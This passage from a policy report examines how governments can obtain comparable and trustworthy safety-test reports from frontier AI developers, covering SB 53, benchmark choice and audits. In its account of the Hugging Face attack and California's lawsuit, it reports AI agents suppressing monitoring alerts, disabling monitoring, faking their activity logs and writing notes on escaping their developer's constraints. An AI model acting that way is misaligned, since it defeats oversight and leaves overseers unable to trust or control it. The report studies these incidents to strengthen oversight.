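NIST's guidance, including its 2024 draft guidelines on misuse risk, is broader and voluntary. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 document from NIST's AI Safety Institute in support of several STREAM criteria, including those on describing threats and checking automated grading, so NIST can influence reports even when developers don't use its guidance directly. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework, tells companies to determine their own "risk tolerances". Two companies that follow this advice could get the same score and reach opposite conclusions.

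Government institutes can make results more consistent by testing models together, because when their results differ they can compare set-ups and find out why. In the joint exercise that used Cybench, they compared the effects of different token limits, which an outsider can't do when each tester publishes a single score. AISI and its American counterpart have also jointly tested Kimi K3, and the institutes' international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss best practice.

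SecureBio used AISI's Inspect software to run its practical biology tasks on GPT-5.5. Shared software removes one source of variation, but testers still choose their own token limits and scoring rules. Developers also don't have to follow the institutes' methods.

#### Work by industry and researchers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts information into what companies should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. This could help an official get details too sensitive for a system card, provided that companies count officials among the trusted experts. In February 2026, the Forum published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, its first report on applying safety frameworks to a single kind of risk. Neither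 document is binding, and companies that agree on what to disclose may still run different tests.

Other groups have proposed standards with a narrower reach. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for reports on internal use under the EU's code and the US state laws. This could save companies work, but the format mainly covers safeguards and remaining risks. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a major research conference require more evidence from papers that report tests of dangerous capabilities, whatever the result. That is a good rule because claims that a model is safe need as much checking as claims that it is dangerous, but developers don't have to submit their system cards to a conference.

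### What a comparable report would contain

For an official to compare two developers' results, each report would need to state:

- the exact version of the model, how it differs from the released one, and which safeguards were on
- the name and edition of the test, the number of questions used, and any change to their format
- the number of correct, incorrect and refused answers, with partly helpful refusals counted separately
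- the prompts, tools, memory settings and any extra training, with one result from a common set-up and one from the developer's best
- the limits on tokens, time and cost, with scores at several budgets
- the number of attempts at each task and the result of each attempt
- how many times the model broke the rules, how testers looked for this, and the score under each way of counting it
- when the questions became public, and how the model did on newer ones
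- how people did on the same questions in the same format, and who those people were
- the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion, written down before the test

The EU's Model Report already covers several of these points. A mandate could require the rest without prescribing a particular test. Some details would have to go to officials confidentially, but developers could publish the token limit and the number of refusals without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

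The extra testing needn't cost much for the simpler tasks. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at a limit of 50 million tokens, so ten attempts at each of its 95 narrow cyber tasks would cost about $9,500. Testers can use the same runs to calculate scores at lower token limits. Full network simulations and trials with people cost far more, so requiring fewer repetitions of those would be reasonable.

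### A fixed test or a free choice

Developers have a lot of choice in which tests they use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows one developer using biology tests from SecureBio, FutureHouse and Faculty.ai, among others. Another company can choose a different set and do equally good work, but an official can't compare the two companies' results, even if complete reports make it clear how the tests differ.

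The choice of test can change an estimate of how far one model is behind another. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a gap of four months. On another test, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which makes the gap seven months.

If a law required every developer to use the same test, results would be comparable, but the test might soon be useless. With the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra scored 62.7% about five months after GPT-5.5 came out. An agency that started writing a rule around that test in the spring might have finished when the test was already nearly too easy for the best models. Developers might also train their models on similar questions, which would raise scores more than ability.

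The best compromise is probably to require a short common test and let developers choose the rest. A government institute could write the common questions, keep them secret and replace some of them every year. To compare scores across versions, it would need to run a few models on both the old and new ones. Suppose one model scores 80% on the old version and 50% on the new one, and a later model scores 65% on the new one. An official could say the later model is probably better, even though nobody gave it the old test.

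The common test would show how companies compare, and the developers' own tests would be better for finding new dangers. The institute would have to run the common test itself or closely control access to the questions, because any developer that sees them could leak them. It would also need enough staff to write new questions before the old ones become too easy. That would be difficult for the small American centre with its current budget.

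## How far a government can rely on what developers report

A report can include every detail an official needs for a comparison and still mislead, because the company that writes it has an interest in the result. Officials can usually trust an alarming report more than a reassuring one. A company that admits to a dangerous capability invites questions, delays and perhaps a lawsuit, so it has little reason to make one up. Some companies may still have a reason to exaggerate, since a model that frightens officials may impress investors, and strict rules may hold back smaller rivals. But a company can honestly report that it found no dangerous capability when it didn't test the model thoroughly.

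### The incentive not to look

Officials need to know how thoroughly a developer tested an unreported model to judge how likely it is to be dangerous. Suppose developers build 100 new models, and 50 of them could seriously help a novice make a weapon. Thorough tests catch 90% of those 50, and light tests catch 20%. If every developer tests thoroughly, officials receive 45 reports, and five of the 55 unreported models (9%) are dangerous. If every developer tests lightly, officials receive ten reports, and 40 of the 90 unreported models (44%) are dangerous.

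A duty to report only what tests find makes light testing more attractive. A developer that tests thoroughly pays more for its tests and has a 45% chance of having to report, with whatever delay and scrutiny follow, compared with a 10% chance for one that tests lightly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that if a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

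California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that does no such assessment has nothing to summarise. The law also makes large developers follow their published safety frameworks. A company that has promised these assessments in its framework therefore can't simply stop doing them, but it writes the framework itself and can revise it to remove the promise.

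The incentive applies to incidents too. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack had led the company to review 141,000 of its test logs. The review uncovered the three breaches by its models, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). If Anthropic had not reviewed the logs, it would have had nothing to disclose.

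Companies do have other reasons to test. They want to know whether a model is safe to sell, and ignorance would be a poor defence if the model later helped to kill someone. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical even though it had already paused some internal work over concerns about the model. But OpenAI is rich and closely watched, and a developer that is short of money and a few months behind its competitors might choose differently.

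### Required tests and protected reports

The most direct remedy is to require the tests as well as the report. If every developer of a covered model had to run a hacking test and a weapons test with a stated amount of computing power, a company would gain much less from not looking for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI now supports something similar for incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, wants the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation.

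A developer can still do only the minimum testing required, and a law can list only the dangers that lawmakers have thought of. A mandate should therefore require some open-ended red-teaming and make companies report who did it and for how many hours. Officials can check those facts more easily than they can judge whether the testers were imaginative.

Legal protection can also encourage companies to report, by reducing the legal risk of doing so. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, shows why companies want it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's own report from the previous month that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Company lawyers who read that complaint may well advise disclosing less in future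 reports.

Complete immunity would go too far, because a careless company could escape a penalty by confessing first. Representative Moran's bill avoids this by allowing lawsuits based on independent evidence.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. This could work well for tracking trends, such as how often models try to deceive their testers, but officials can't ask for stronger safeguards on a particular dangerous model without knowing whose it is. There are also so few frontier developers that the details would often identify the company.

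They also favour periodic reports over reports tied to a release, partly because a release date gives a company a reason to rush its assessment. Periodic reporting seems right for routine results, as long as companies must still report a dangerous discovery by a separate, short deadline.

### What companies have promised in writing

California's law and the EU's code both rely heavily on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

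Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, more than Anthropic, because different companies do well on different criteria.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
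| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The widest gap is in governance, which matters a great deal when officials have to take a company's word. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which is one reason to require open-ended red-teaming by law.

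The grades measure what companies have written down, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly, and one that ignores its own excellent framework would score well. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. A score of 18% is therefore better evidence of how little an official could hold the company to than of how much the company does.

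Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so developers could all lower their standards without any of them breaking a promise.

SB 53 may unintentionally encourage vague promises. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a precise commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one. Some companies had already weakened their commitments without a clear explanation before the law took effect. Its fines probably didn't cause those changes, but they give companies little reason to reverse them.

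### California's first year under SB 53

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards were meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

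Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's defence that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on proxy tests and staff judgement.

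OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the dispute shows how a company can benefit from its own unclear drafting. If a safeguard depends on whether a model has an ability that nobody can measure well, a company may be able to avoid the safeguard by running a weak test. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law mostly requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

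#### The incident the law didn't cover

The attack on Hugging Face was a bigger test of SB 53, and the state concluded that the law didn't require a report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Cal OES later said that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

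Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. When they wrote, in July, the public also didn't know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

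In late August, about two weeks after Snow's testimony, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is good evidence of deception. Whether the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is still arguable. The law requires a report only if it did, but officials would need a detailed report to settle that question.

This gap was largely deliberate. The California Assembly committee's analysis lists late amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another amendment exempted a company's false statements if they were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had barely tested its model might honestly believe it was safe, although a court could find that belief unreasonable.

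Even a company that wanted to comply faced some uncertainty about how and when to report. In February, Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving contact details on its website instead. The law also requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it but doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes. If the word means the first credible sign of trouble, an investigation as long as the 30 days OpenAI spent on the Medicare breach would miss the deadline for an incident covered by the law. If it means a confirmed finding, a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

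Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first official figures may come from Cal OES's annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the report lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether no covered incidents occurred or companies failed to report them.

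#### What the state learned by asking

California learned more by demanding information. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the autumn and sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these figures, but if they are right, OpenAI had publicly reported no more than a third of the incidents it knew of. The unpublished incidents may have been minor.

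California's lawyers also say OpenAI has not answered their "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In September, it had published a new framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

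The lawsuit doesn't appear to rest on SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. California is seeking the profits from any misconduct, $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and a court order to change how OpenAI operates. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company far more than the penalties.

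### Auditors, government testers and whistleblowers

An independent auditor can read internal records that a company would not put in a report. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits of leading developers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, left the audits out of SB 53. He said in February that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

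Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315, which became law in July, requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will see redacted summaries. But the auditors will check whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company whose framework commits it to almost nothing could pass every year.

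An auditor also needs to be free to follow the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, published a great deal about what the agents did, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked. Their report therefore couldn't show whether managers had ignored earlier warnings.

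According to Semafor, METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI paid for. It is fair for a developer to pay for an investigation of its own mistakes. But an auditor that needs the developer's money, access and permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A law could require the company to pay while letting the government choose the auditor and set the scope. California has since passed a law creating a framework for independent organisations that can test frontier models before release.

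Government testers can check a claim about a model's capabilities by running the model themselves, and they don't have to repeat every test. Suppose a developer reports 20 results, and five of them understate what the model can do. A tester who reruns three tests chosen at random has a 60% chance of picking at least one of the five. With five reruns, the chance is 81%. A developer that doesn't know which tests will be picked has good reason to run all 20 properly. For a fair check, the tester needs the same version of the model and enough skill to get good results from it.

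CAISI and AISI have mostly worked with companies that agreed to give them access. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline, although government testing would be most useful in that case. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it doesn't need a company's consent. Even so, testers who run a model for a month won't see what the company's own agents did earlier, during training.

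Employees may have seen what a developer's reports leave out. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) mentions notes in which an agent explained how others could escape OpenAI's constraints, and tests run with monitoring systems disconnected. It also quotes an account, sourced to four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from their tests. The attorneys general said they were working from the public record. Insiders' accounts to journalists seem to have been more useful to them than anything OpenAI had to file.

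SB 53 lets employees sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can sue a company for failing to report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections late in the process. This was a mistake, because outside specialists do some of the red-teaming and may be the first to see a model give a dangerous answer.

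Whistleblowers have limits too. An employee may know only part of a project or misread an ordinary fault, and officials cannot count on anyone coming forward. A tip is most useful when the agency that receives it can demand the company's records.

Victims are unlikely to be able to supply information that developers leave out. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told California legislators that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks someone had launched with a frontier model. The developer's records may be the only way to find out whether an attacker used one.

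### Objections to mandatory reporting

#### Cost

OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rules like those OpenAI wants would cost smaller developers more and could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from competition. In 2025, OpenAI had itself warned California that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs.

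These complaints are mainly about safeguards and monitoring, which cost far more than reporting results. SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. Kimura himself accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they also help OpenAI.

The objection is stronger against required tests, particularly long trials with volunteers. Governments could share the cost of these tests. At the August hearing, Anthropic's representative asked legislators to support organisations that build realistic tests, including simulations of California's most critical networks. Public money for such tests would help smaller developers and make the government less dependent on companies' own tests.

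#### Trade secrets and leaks

xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument is much stronger against a duty to publish than against a confidential report to an agency.

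SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and employees' reports from California's public records law. The text published by Counsel Stack also requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports on.

These rules won't stop someone from stealing a report. If five agencies each had a copy and an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be almost 10%. If the leaked report contained a working attack, someone could also learn from it how to use that attack.

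But keeping the information in one place has a drawback. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company has already borne most of the expense once it has produced a report, and that the report does little good in a state agency with no power to act on it. Governments can reduce this problem by sharing conclusions widely and technical details with few people. A hospital needs to know which software to fix, while an official deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards needs the scores and the number of attempts. Neither needs the prompts or the attack code, which a government tester could inspect at the company's office or in a classified facility.

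#### Compelled speech

xAI also claims that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The case is on appeal. The Open Markets Institute, which joined a brief defending the law, thinks the outcome could influence transparency rules across the United States.

A ruling on training data wouldn't settle whether a government can demand the results of safety tests. A challenge to a reporting mandate would probably be strongest against a duty to publish opinions, such as whether a risk is acceptable, and weakest against a duty to give an agency facts, such as how many questions a model answered correctly. Such facts are also more useful to officials than the opinions.

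#### State laws and a single federal rule

The Trump administration wants one national policy instead of separate state laws. This makes sense for national security, since states often lack the expertise and resources to judge a dangerous model, as Arnold and Llerena acknowledge. But complying with several state laws may be less of a burden than it sounds. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so a company reporting one mostly has to deal with different deadlines and recipients.

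The stronger reply is that Congress hasn't passed a federal rule to replace the state ones. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing too. Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to override state laws on AI risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. SB 53 allows California officials to send some reports to the federal government, so a state law can serve a national purpose until Congress acts. But some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, the reports federal security officials would probably most want to see.

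#### Too few people to read the reports

A shortage of skilled officials is the hardest problem to fix by rewording a law. Governments can hire outside auditors and share work with allies. The EU's AI Act allows confidential information to go to countries with suitable agreements. American officials could therefore in principle learn from the detailed Model Reports that companies give the European Commission, but they would still need staff who could understand them.

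In the Carnegie report on California's law, Ziosi and co-authors say the state's first choices include how to triage incidents, which companies to cover, and how detailed those companies' frameworks should be. They also recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The first year of SB 53 supports both recommendations, because the state has had few ways to verify companies' claims without a subpoena.

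The careers of the report's contributors suggest how hard it will be to hire enough experts. One member of the writing group now works for Cal OES, another for Anthropic, and one of the advisers for OpenAI. An agency with only a few experts could start by reading every alarming report from developers and checking a random sample of the reassuring ones against the companies' records.
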